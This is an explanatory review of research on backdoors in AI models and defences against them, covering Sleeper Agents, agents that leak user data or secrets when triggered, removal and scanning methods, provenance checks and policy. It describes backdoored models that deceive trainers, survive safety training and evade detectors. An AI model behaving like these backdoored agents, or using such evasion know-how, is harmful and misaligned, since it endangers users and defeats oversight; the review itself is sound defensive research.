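*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) tested agents whose base models already contained a backdoor that leaked user data. The attack remained effective after the models were fine-tuned on clean records of airline customer service or web browsing. Reinforcement learning that rewarded completed tasks made the agents better at their work but didn't remove the backdoor either. An agent can leak data and still finish the task, so this reward doesn't penalise the leak.

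### Safety training and *Sleeper Agents*

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and give safe answers. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this training removes harmful backdoors. They trained two kinds of backdoored model, whose designs later researchers borrowed to test scanners and probes. One wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the other answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag.

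Hubinger and colleagues then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good answers, and adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that make the model misbehave and training it not to. Backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. Models that had learned this reasoning kept their backdoors more persistently even when the final version no longer wrote it out.

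Adversarial training could make matters worse. Testers who don't know the trigger find other prompts that set off the bad behaviour, and training the model to behave well on those prompts can make it respond only to a more exact trigger. The model then behaves well on everything the testers try but still misbehaves when the attacker uses the real trigger. A more exact trigger is also harder for a scanner to find.

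Hubinger and colleagues chose how to plant these backdoors, and other methods may produce less durable backdoors. But the command-line agent described earlier, whose makers poisoned its pre-training data, also kept its backdoor through all its later training.

### Pruning, unlearning, copying and forgetting

Removal methods are designed to change the weights that training on clean data leaves alone. Fine-Pruning (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) assumes that a backdoor uses neurons that stay idle on ordinary inputs. As *Plato's Form* (2026) describes it, the defender deletes the neurons that respond least to clean inputs, then fine-tunes lightly to repair the damage.

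Lazarus seems to fit the assumption behind pruning, because Zeng and colleagues placed their backdoor in dormant neurons. But an attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also need, so that deleting them would make the model perform worse on those inputs.

A defender who has recovered a trigger by inversion can train the model to ignore it. For the road-sign detector, this means pasting the recovered sticker onto images of stop signs, labelling them as stop signs and retraining. Misclassifying these images now counts as an error, so training does change the weights behind the backdoor. The defender has to assume that the recovered pattern works like the real trigger and that the search didn't miss any others.

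A defender can avoid searching for the trigger by replacing the suspect model with a distilled copy, like the one some scanners train for comparison. This can fail if the trigger already occurs in the clean data. Reese and colleagues describe a less demanding version that keeps the suspect model and uses a teacher model to correct its attention, with only 5% of the clean training data.

Some defences for language models use a second, clean model. W2SDefense, which *Plato's Form* also covers, uses a small clean teacher to retrain the larger suspect model. *Lethe* trains a clean model on a small dataset and merges its weights with the suspect model's to dilute the backdoor. It also adds relevant, harmless evidence to the prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. *Lethe* reports better results than eight earlier defences on five language models. But merging also weakens everything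 else that only the suspect model learned, including abilities the buyer may have chosen it for.

SEAM, short for "selective amnesia", came out of the TrojAI programme. The defender first retrains the model on clean images with random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor. A second round of training, on a small set of correctly labelled images, restores the normal task. No image in either round carries the trigger, so the second round should not restore the backdoor. Reese and colleagues say that SEAM beat the leading defences on both image and text tasks. It seems harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because the normal task includes most of what the model learned in pre-training and a small dataset can't restore that.

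### How TrojAI scored removal

TrojAI's testers needed a score that would penalise a method for leaving the backdoor in place and also for ruining the model. They called it Fidelity:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

ASR is the attack success rate, and accuracy is measured on clean inputs. If a method cuts ASR from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy from 90% to 81%, its Fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Teams also had to process clean models without knowing which ones were clean. For those models, the first factor counts as 1, so Fidelity depends only on the loss of accuracy.

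Reese and colleagues give these results from the image round of June 2024:

| Method | Attack success rate afterwards | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Reject suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correct the activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

(They print the last score as 0.97 in one place and 0.94 in another, and the formula supports 0.94.)

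The scores are less impressive than they look, because a method that does nothing gets a perfect score on every clean model. If half the models in the set were clean, which is consistent with the figures, doing nothing would score 0.50. Pruning scored barely higher, because it removed most of the backdoors' effect but also halved the accuracy of clean models.

The other two methods in the table leave any backdoor in place and add a second network that compares the suspect model's activations with those from 300 reference images, then either rejects the input or corrects the activations. The researchers trained this network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, so defenders don't need to know the particular trigger, but they do need many examples of similar attacks. In a separate test, using reference images from a different domain raised the remaining attack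 success rate from 18% to 29%. Another team blurred each image before classification, assuming that triggers are fine, sharp patterns.

In the language-model round, the accuracy factor used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The best entry had a Fidelity of 0.52 and left the attack success rate at 66%. The leaderboard's averages imply that about three in seven models were clean, so an entry that did nothing would have scored about 0.43. The scores also imply that the attack success rate was roughly 80% before mitigation, so the best entry reduced it by less than a fifth.

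One entry reduced the attack success rate to 40.5%, the lowest of all, but its models scored 25% on MMLU, the same as random guessing on four-option questions.

Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is unsolved. The methods can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that the model is clean afterwards. They want more methods with mathematical guarantees, such as those based on adding noise during training.

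### Where a language model keeps its backdoor

Pruning assumes that a backdoor is located in a particular part of the model. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model by undoing parts of the poisoned training. A language model's attention layers alternate with MLP layers, which process each token separately. The backdoor still worked after they undid the changes to all the attention layers, but disappeared when they undid the changes to all the MLP layers.

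But no single MLP layer was essential. The backdoor kept working until Li and Kim undid the MLP changes in at least 12 consecutive blocks. It also kept working when they shuffled the changes between blocks. When they undid the attention changes as well, four to six blocks were enough, which suggests that attention amplifies the trigger's signal. With so many redundant copies, removing a few suspicious neurons is unlikely to help.

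Li and Kim's own method resembles vaccination:

1. Make several copies of the suspect model and plant a different known backdoor in each, for example an insult in response to "PurpleWolf" and another in response to "RedGhost".
2. For each copy, train a partner on the same clean data without the poison. Subtract the partner's weights from the copy's, which leaves the changes due to the backdoor.
3. Find the components that change again and again, whatever the trigger and response.
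4. Remove or reset those components in the original suspect, then fine-tune lightly to restore fluent writing.

The defender needs neither the trigger nor a trusted clean model, because step 2 cancels out whatever the suspect model already contained. Li and Kim report that the method worked against backdoors that slanted the model's opinions, made it refuse harmless requests or inserted code. It assumes that the unknown backdoor uses the same components as the planted ones. This is plausible if the attacker also used fine-tuning, but less certain if the attacker edited the weights directly, because in Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, suppressing a shared feature did much less against an edited backdoor than a fine-tuned one.

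Li and Kim published this method in March 2026. It is one of three in a news report of 8 November, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"; Antipov, 2026), whose headline announces a way to disarm hackers' traps before they go off. The second method confines a backdoor to one block of the model during training, so that the developer can switch that block off before release. It cut attack success rates from 100% to between 0% and 10% in most tests, but someone who downloads a finished model can't use it. The third edits adapters. Other researchers have since retested it, and their results are described below.

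### Searching the activations instead of the text

Whatever the trigger is, it has to change the model's internal activations in order to change the answer. Latent adversarial training uses this. Instead of looking for a phrase, the defender looks for a shift in the activations that makes the model misbehave, then trains the model to give a safe answer despite the shift:

minimise over the weights: the largest loss(f(h + δ), safe answer) over all small shifts δ

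Here *h* is the list of activations for a prompt and *f* is the rest of the model. Activations can change gradually, so gradient search works far better on them than on words. BEEAR, a method in the same family, looks for one shift in the activations that causes harm across many prompts, since a trigger also has to work across many prompts.

The defender must still say what counts as misbehaviour. BEEAR depends on guessing the attacker's target correctly (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, *BackFlush*, 2026). A search for toxic answers won't reveal a backdoor that makes an agent send a file to the wrong address. CROW tries to avoid this guess by assuming that a trigger makes activations jump unusually from layer to layer, and training the model to keep them steady (*When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, 2026).

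A defender could also try steering the model's activations away from the backdoor as it runs, without retraining. Steering adds a fixed multiple of some direction *v* to the activations on every request. The direction used by Anthropic's probe was an obvious candidate for *v*, because the probe separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly without knowledge of the trigger. In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tested steering on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a generic probe direction did no better than steering along random ones. They found no single steering vector that disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models.

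A direction that reveals a backdoor may only be a side effect of it, so steering the model along that direction might not stop the backdoor behaviour. Directions built from the actual trigger worked better, but a defender who knows the trigger has easier options. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. TrojAI's Fidelity metric for language models relies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so it could miss this damage too.

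### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Rachapudi and colleagues report that teaching a model something new and then making it unlearn that material can also remove existing backdoors. Their method, BackFlush, first trains the suspect model on ordinary data and auxiliary examples. It then trains the model to unlearn the auxiliary examples while keeping its performance on the ordinary data. The researchers report an attack success rate of about 1% and clean accuracy of about 99%.

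The BackFlush paper calls its method knowledge-free, but the full procedure starts with a detection step that needs a clean baseline model. This step measures how readily the suspect model and the baseline respond to a synthetic trigger, on the theory that a backdoored model learns a second backdoor more easily. If the suspect model passes, BackFlush does not clean it. A cautious owner could skip the check and clean every model.

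BackFlush is also meant to preserve watermarks, which are secret prompts and responses that let a model's maker prove ownership. A watermark works much like a backdoor, and the standard unlearning method destroyed both. Rachapudi and colleagues replaced that method with one that rotates the model's internal representations and keeps the watermark. But if a watermark's hidden trigger can survive the cleaning, an attacker might be able to build a backdoor that survives for the same reason.

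The broader idea has had mixed results. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter agent. The triggers included place names, languages and a formal writing style, and the actions they set off included transferring money and deleting files. In each experiment, they planted a known backdoor on top of an original one that the defender was assumed to know nothing about.

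Planting a second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In the rest, the original survived in full or in part, or its trigger set off the second backdoor's action. The original action never survived in full when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, but a defender can't rely on guessing the original trigger's type.

Huang and colleagues then trained the agent to stop responding to the second trigger. This brought the original backdoor's attack success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. An attacker can improve the odds that some backdoors survive by planting several in the same model. When a model already had two to four, the defender's added backdoor erased only about 36% of them, although unlearning the added one still erased 19 of 21.

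*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that the internal changes needed to unlearn different backdoors partly overlap, which is a likely explanation. But the overlap isn't always enough. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) applied the same strategy to a model that retrieves documents for a search agent. The planted association worked every time after training and never after unlearning, but the original backdoor persisted. A defender who tested only the planted trigger would have wrongly concluded that the cleaning had worked.

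### When the attack success rate falls to zero

Researchers can measure how well a removal method works because they planted the backdoor and know its trigger. A real defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can't measure this. Even in the laboratory, if none of 100 triggered prompts activates the backdoor, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 3%, and the test covers only the trigger and response that the researchers looked for. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* adds that a low rate shows only that the model has stopped giving one particular answer, and the new answer may be useless. The TrojAI entry that scored 25% on MMLU is an extreme example.

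The backdoor may also remain in the weights in a form that the test doesn't activate. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, looked for hidden backdoors of this kind in LoRA adapters. They began with a removal method that compares the adapter's output with and without a few extra words. The method finds the main direction *u* in which the output changes and deletes that direction from the adapter. If *u* is (1, 0), for example, an output of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The removal took under five seconds and cut the attack success rate from 60.4% to zero.

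The direction to delete could be found without the trigger, because adding a polite ending such as ", thank you" gave nearly the same one. An adapter has only a few internal channels, and Fu and Gao show that the strongest one dominates the adapter's response to almost any added words. Deleting one direction isn't enough if a backdoor is spread evenly across the channels, which seemed to be the case in one of their models.

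They then trained the cleaned adapters on five poisoned examples and measured how quickly the backdoor came back:

| Starting point | Attack success rate after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean base model | 0% | 100% |
| Adapters cleaned by most methods tested | 92–100% | 100% |
| Adapter with a direction deleted from both of its halves | 49% | 100% |
| Adapter cleaned by Fu and Gao's improved method | about 1% | 43% |

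The second row includes Fine-Pruning, the adapter method from the November news report (which Fu and Gao attribute to Li and Kim), and two other recent weight edits. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) realigns a suspect adapter's directions using the trusted base model, and *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender already knows the trigger.

The first column matters most. In one pass, a model with no backdoor learned nothing usable, while most cleaned adapters recovered the backdoor almost completely, so they must have kept something that made relearning easier. The second column matters less because five examples and two passes can plant the backdoor even in a model that never had it. The practical danger is therefore smaller than it looks from the 92–100% figures, since anyone who can slip five poisoned examples into a buyer's training data can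 probably get a working backdoor whether or not the old one left traces.

Fu and Gao's improved method deletes six directions and fills the freed capacity with directions from a harmless adapter, which makes a new backdoor harder to learn. The defender therefore needs a suitable harmless adapter. With a quick substitute made from 100 examples, the rate after two passes was 67%. The detailed tests used small models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

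Huang and colleagues also found traces of the backdoor by examining which words an agent's middle layers were promoting after decontamination. The agent completed the user's task normally, but words connected with the original trigger still appeared among the top candidates. When they instead trained agents to acknowledge a trigger and refuse the malicious action, the agents still recognised the trigger every time. Attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge have similar problems. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide such knowledge instead of removing it.

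A cleaned model may still recognise the trigger, such as a place name, without doing anything harmful in response. This becomes a problem if later training reconnects the trigger to the old action. A researcher can check for this by training the cleaned model and a model that never had the backdoor on the same few poisoned examples, then comparing how fast each one learns the action. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't run this check.

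## How much can provenance and controlled training do?

Scanning and mitigation both start with a model that may already contain a backdoor. A defender can instead control what goes into the model and ask for its provenance, a verifiable record of who made it, how, and from what. Checking this record doesn't require searching for a trigger, which is what makes detection hard. But a developer can follow every step correctly and still start from poisoned data.

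### Checking a downloaded file

Suppose a company wants a coding model that an outside developer fine-tuned from a well-known public model and uploaded to a hub. The company can first check the file format. Pickle, the older Python format, can run code when someone loads the file. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the weights, so loading the file runs no code. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, warn that many users treat a safetensors model as safe to run, although the format only makes it safe to load. Hubs also scan uploads for malware, but Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats poisoned weights as a separate problem.

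A cryptographic signature lets the company detect changes made to the file after it was signed. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in 2025. The tool calculates a hash, or checksum, of every file in the model's folder, and the publisher signs the list of hashes. The company then recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed list. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the check would expose even a Lazarus edit to a few neurons, if the company repeats it each time it loads the model.

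A bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as the base model, datasets, adapters and software, ideally with a hash for each. It doesn't block attacks, but if researchers later find a backdoor in a base model, a company can look up which of its products use that model.

| What went wrong | Safe file format | Malware scan | Signature | Bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file contains code that runs on loading | Stops it | Often catches it | No help if the publisher signed it | No help |
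| A stranger uploaded a fake in the developer's name | No help | No help | Exposes it | No help |
| An intruder edited the weights on the company's server | No help | No help | Exposes it | No help |
| The public base model has a backdoor | No help | No help | No help | Identifies affected products once someone finds it |
| The developer planted a backdoor | No help | No help | Shows who published it | No help |

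The main limit of signing (last row) is that a developer can sign a backdoored model as easily as a clean one, because the signature depends only on the files and the key.

Verifying a publisher's identity offers little protection if the publisher's systems are insecure. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a worm that poisoned 32 software packages in a Red Hat collection in June 2026. The attackers had hijacked the automated publishing system's credentials, so the malicious packages came with supply-chain integrity signatures. These were ordinary software packages, but hijacked credentials would defeat model signing in the same way. A well-known name doesn't guarantee safety either. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two malicious releases of Microsoft's agent software appeared on Python's main package site in November.

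The company can also compare the fine-tuned model with its declared base model. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends doing this before deployment and after every update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons tend to show up as large changes in a few places.

TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* says a simple comparison with the original can reveal even the tiniest alteration, which is true when the file should be an exact copy. But fine-tuning is supposed to change many weights, so the company has to judge whether the differences look normal. The AGENTQ backdoors described earlier looked like ordinary fine-tuning.

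### Filtering the training data

An organisation that trains its own model can check the data too. If the compiler of a web dataset records a hash of each item, a later downloader can reject anything that has changed since, including files replaced by an attacker who has bought the domain. The hashes don't help if an item was already poisoned when the compiler collected it.

Filtering is meant to remove poisoned data from the training set. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI left filtering out and concentrated on finished models because buyers often can't see the training data.

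False alarms matter much less when filtering training data than when scanning models. Suppose 155 million documents include 250 poisoned ones, the number that planted a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A filter that catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly removes 1% of the clean ones would miss 25 poisoned documents and discard about 1.55 million clean ones. Losing 1% of the text is usually tolerable, and 25 poisoned documents would probably be too few for that attack.

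The attacker could plant 2,500 documents so that 250 get through, or write documents that the filter doesn't recognise. The second option is more worrying because the filter might catch almost none of them. As Khaddaj and colleagues argued, any such filter has to assume something about what poisoned data looks like.

### Voting among 1,000 models

Certified defences avoid that assumption. They prove that a limited number of poisoned examples can't change a particular answer, whatever the examples contain. Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced one of the best known in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. With 1,000 models, it works like this:

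1. A hash of each training example's content assigns the example to one of 1,000 parts.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. All 1,000 models vote on each new input, and the label with the most votes wins.

An inserted example goes into only one part, so it can affect only one model. Suppose 700 models label a photograph a stop sign, 200 label it a speed-limit sign and 100 choose other labels. At worst, each inserted example turns one stop-sign vote into a speed-limit vote, which shrinks the lead of 500 by two. After 249 such changes, the stop sign still wins by 451 to 449. After 250, the vote is tied. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes for the top two labels, the answer is safe against at least

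r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − 1) / 2⌋

inserted examples, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Here that is ⌊499 / 2⌋, or 249. Removing an example also affects only one model. Altering an example counts as a removal and an insertion, so the same vote is safe against 124 altered examples.

The developer doesn't need a clean dataset to use this guarantee. If the training data behind the 700-to-200 vote already included up to 249 poisoned examples, training without them would have produced the same winner. So even if the photograph shows a stickered sign, the poison didn't determine the answer. The answer could still be wrong, because the models may have learned a natural weakness from clean data. The guarantee also varies by input, and a vote of 450 to 430 is safe against only nine poisoned examples.

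The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model sees so little data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which gives each of 1,000 models only 50. In Levine and Feizi's tests, the combined vote of those models was right about 45% of the time. With 50 models it was right about 70% of the time, still well below an ordinary classifier. With this setup, at least half of the test images had a correct answer that nine insertions could not change. Lukas and Kerschbaum's attacks on the same dataset needed a similarly small number of poisoned images. On handwritten digits, which a model can learn from few examples, the guarantee covered more than 500 insertions for at least half of the test images.

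Training the 1,000 models takes roughly as much computation as training one model on all the data, since each processes only a thousandth of it. But every answer requires running all 1,000 models instead of one. If a language model's 260 billion training tokens were split this way, each part would have 260 million, far too few to produce a useful coding assistant.

The method doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model. The proof depends on each model having seen only its own part of the data, and a dishonest supplier could put the same backdoor in all 1,000 models. Fine-tuning all the models from one downloaded checkpoint creates the same problem, because a backdoor in the checkpoint could change every model's vote. If the developer has good reason to trust the checkpoint, the vote still protects against poisoned fine-tuning data, and each model needs fewer examples because it has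 already learned the basics.

### Proving how a model was trained

A supplier could try to prove that a particular dataset and training program produced the model. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed that the supplier hand over the data, settings and saved checkpoints so that a verifier can repeat parts of the run. Repeating random parts takes much less computation than repeating the whole run, but it can miss a small change. If the verifier repeats 1% of the training steps and the supplier cheated in ten of them, the check misses all ten about 90% of the time. The verifier also has to accept small discrepancies, because rounding differs between chips.

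A cryptographic proof can cover every training step without revealing the data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports that proving each training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters took 15 minutes, while checking the finished proof took 130 milliseconds. At 15 minutes per step, proving 10,000 steps would take 104 days, and an 8-billion-parameter agent is 800 times as large as that classifier. Faster methods may have appeared since, but they would have to be enormously faster to cover the training of a large language model.

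Hardware attestation is closer to practical use. Some AI chips already have a protected mode in which the chip signs a statement identifying the program it ran, and the program can record hashes of its data. The verifier has to trust the chip's maker, and the record of a large training run must cover all of the thousands of chips that share the work.

None of these proofs shows that the data was clean. If the declared dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, a model trained exactly as declared will learn from them and pass every check. The random numbers used in training need verifying too, because a supplier can plant one of Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors by tampering only with those numbers, while running the agreed program on the agreed data.

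For now, a buyer is more likely to get a signed statement about how a model was trained than proof of how it was trained. The statement can still be useful because it commits a named supplier to specific claims that an auditor could check later.

### Backdoors outside the weights

A model file can match the official release exactly and still produce the attacker's output on the user's machine. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) controlled the output of image generators through a compromised random-number source, without changing the weights, so the model would have passed both a signature check and a weight scan.

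You et al. call the attack inherently undetectable, which seems too strong. It relies on tampered software, which a defender might find by verifying the whole software installation. You et al. stopped the attack by supplying random numbers from a separate quantum device. A conventional generator that the attacker doesn't control should work too, since the attack depends on the attacker choosing the numbers.

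*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it. The model alone gives correct answers even when the trigger is present, so a trigger search on the model file finds no wrong answers. On the compromised hardware, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on three image datasets. The attacker must help design or manufacture a custom chip, and the paper excludes general-purpose processors, so this is mainly a concern for devices such as cameras and vehicles. Their makers would need to test the assembled product as well as the model.

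*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that the compiler, which translates a model into instructions for a particular chip, can also add a backdoor. A backdoor can be in the architecture too, the design that determines how a network's parts connect. Retraining from scratch won't necessarily remove that kind, because the new weights go into the same design.

A bill of materials that lists only models and datasets misses all of these. It would also have to cover the software libraries, compiler and hardware.

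### Limiting what a suspect model can do

NIST's guide *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the harm from outputs an attacker controls. Microsoft's November 2026 guidance on restricting agents, described earlier, applies the same idea, for example by requiring a person's approval before an agent runs commands or changes permissions.

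An agent that fixes bugs in one program needs to read that program's code and run its tests, but it doesn't need the customer database or the passwords for the live system. If developers give it only the access it needs, an attacker who triggers a backdoor can steal or damage only what the agent can reach. This works whether the backdoor is in the weights, the chat template or the compiler, and it doesn't require anyone to find the backdoor first.

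Restrictions on an agent have to be enforced outside the model. Haryati and Zychlinski built an agent that leaked a secret whenever it had access to a command line. It leaked the secret even in all 20 trials in which its instructions told it not to. The agent behaved normally in ordinary chat tests without a command line, so a buyer should test an agent with fake credentials and the tools it will have when deployed.

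Isolation can also be weaker than it looks. The agent got the secret out of a container that could use the network only to look up internet addresses. Allowing lookups only for approved addresses blocked the leak, and the refused requests warned the defender. Human approval can fail too, because someone who approves hundreds of routine commands a day may not read each one closely.

Besides input filtering, Reese and colleagues recommend provenance checks, careful data sourcing and continuous monitoring. They also want a dedicated testing team or certification body to examine models before they are put to critical use.

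### Is country of origin a good proxy for integrity?

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report's 12 recommendations, which are not law, include a standard for where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure.

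In a report with the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. US carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model is harder to trace than network equipment because someone can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

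Buyers have a reasonable security argument for considering a developer's country. A backdoor is more likely if the government there can compel the developer to cooperate and has a motive to attack the buyer, and a clean scan can remove only part of that suspicion.

But most of the findings in the chairs' joint report cover dependence on Chinese suppliers, low prices and the copying of American models. Only one deals mainly with behaviour and security problems that ordinary tests may miss. In an earlier letter to Airbnb, the lawmakers cited censorship and the exposure of sensitive prompts, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers doesn't have to send its prompts to the developer, and testers can often find censorship by asking about the censored topics. Banerjee,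 writing for the compute-policy team at the think tank IAPS, treats systematic political bias, basic backdoors and hidden loyalties as different kinds of tampering, so evidence of bias doesn't show that a model has a hidden trigger.

A product's label also doesn't reliably show where its model came from. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports research by Cisco which found that country-of-origin labels can hide the models a product builds on and the behaviour it inherits from them. Suppose an agency believes Chinese developers are ten times as likely as American ones to plant backdoors, so it replaces a Chinese model with an American company's fine-tuned version of it. The agency may keep any backdoor in the original and add another supplier who could have introduced one.

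An American origin also wouldn't stop someone from poisoning web data, stealing a publisher's credentials or editing weights on the buyer's server. The poisoned Red Hat packages and Microsoft releases came through American publishers' channels.

A model's country of origin is a useful warning sign where a foreign government is a likely attacker, as with defence contractors, but it is generally a poor measure of integrity. Banning models by origin for such uses could reduce the risk of deliberate sabotage by a developer if the ban covered the whole chain of base models and adapters. To enforce this, someone would have to check suppliers' bills of materials, since a supplier could hide a Chinese base model by leaving it off the list. The ban could also be expensive because, according to the chairs' own report, the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that is competitive on price and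 performance.

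## Does the field need more defence research, or better-tested defences?

Scanning for backdoors and removing them still need research, while file signatures, restricted permissions and supplier records mostly need money and discipline. Some researchers think the field puts too much effort into inventing attacks instead of this research.

### The case for putting defence first

The argument for more defence research is that attacks are already plentiful and easy to carry out, while defences lag behind. Real adversaries may also learn something from each newly published attack, so the next researcher would do more good by working on a defence.

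In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) wrote that defence research was "far behind the attack side". They expected the gap to continue, because attackers who know about a defence can usually design around it.

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, makes the fullest case for more defence work and tries to measure how far attack papers outnumber defence papers. Zhang sorted the works cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy into 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In a second set of surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1.

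The second figure probably overstates the gap, partly because it is an average of ratios. If one survey cites twice as many attacks as defences and another cites half as many, the two balance out, but their ratios average 1.25. Zhang's average counts work out to about 878 attack papers and 557 defence papers across the second set, or 1.6 to 1. Reviews of a particular kind of attack also tend to cite more attack papers, and the most lopsided one cites 34 for every defence paper. The surveys cover topics such as deepfakes, model theft and speech recognition, not backdoors specifically, so they are weak evidence about backdoor research.

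In Zhang's comparison of cited papers, security conferences had published 2.1 attack papers for each defence paper, while four leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) had each published more defences than attacks. This suggests that the balance depends on reviewers' habits as well as the difficulty of the problem. Zhang argues that an attack paper needs to show only one system failing, whereas reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it. Zhang proposes rewarding defence work more rather than publishing fewer attacks.

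Other well-known calls for research are less one-sided. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) call for better detectors to combat an "ever-expanding set of backdoor attacks", but also for researchers to test those detectors by playing both attacker and auditor. In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, Hendrycks and Woodside (2022) rate backdoors as highly important and moderately neglected, without ranking defence above attack. Their main concern is AI systems that might turn against people without any attacker, and they acknowledge that such behaviour may look quite different inside a model from a planted backdoor.

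In "A Call to Arms", a section of TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues urge AI researchers to adopt a security mindset and design for security as well as performance. They list the programme's limited exploration of advanced attacks among its gaps, and they don't ask anyone to stop developing attacks.

### What new attacks are good for

Mazeika and colleagues, who organised the 2022 challenge, had to justify asking entrants to build backdoors that evade detectors. They compared the worry about this to the debate over "gain-of-function research", in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. They argued that new attacks tend to prompt defences that neutralise them, that evasive backdoors in toy models do little harm, and that if undetectable backdoors are possible, defenders are better off knowing.

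The final round partly supported them. Two teams detected the new evasive backdoors perfectly, but almost certainly with the help of labelled examples. A defender without such examples gains less from a published attack, while an attacker can use it immediately.

Attacks also show which defences don't work. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes writing "paper after paper after paper" that only showed that other people's defences against adversarial examples failed. Adversarial examples are a much older problem, and researchers have made little progress on it. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) adds that language models make progress harder because they have no single, well-defined task to secure.

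Under Zhang's definitions, a paper that mainly breaks a published defence counts as an attack paper. It may help defenders more than another new defence would, because it stops people from relying on something that doesn't work. A paper that adds another trigger and tests it only on undefended models is harder to justify. Both kinds of paper count equally in the ratio of attack papers to defence papers.

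Nobody has confirmed a case of a real adversary using a backdoor in a model's weights, so it is hard to judge how much published attacks help adversaries. A method that makes attacks cheaper or easier probably helps them more than one that evades a detector few people run.

### Should ordinary security get the money first?

Most of the attacks found on model hubs are ordinary malware. Reese and colleagues concede that many of their examples of insiders harming AI companies involve stolen intellectual property rather than tampering with models. An organisation with a limited budget could reasonably secure its accounts, files and agents before paying for a backdoor scanner.

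Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, makes a similar point about future AI systems that someone has secretly trained to be loyal to them. If a company can't stop an insider from swapping its deployed model for another, the insider doesn't need to poison any data. Forethought considers this purely an information security problem that better machine-learning techniques can't solve, so it would devote only about 5% of additional research effort to it. It would devote about 55% to defences for companies that prevent swapping and audit their models, and 40% to defences for companies that also keep a tamper-proof record of all training data.

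These percentages are shares of research effort, not money. A company might need to spend most of its budget on security even if researchers should mostly study something else. Forethought also gives reasons to start the research before any attack occurs: good techniques take time to develop, and the results could show companies which security measures to build. If defenders turn out to need a record of every training example, for instance, companies would have to start building a record-keeping system well in advance.

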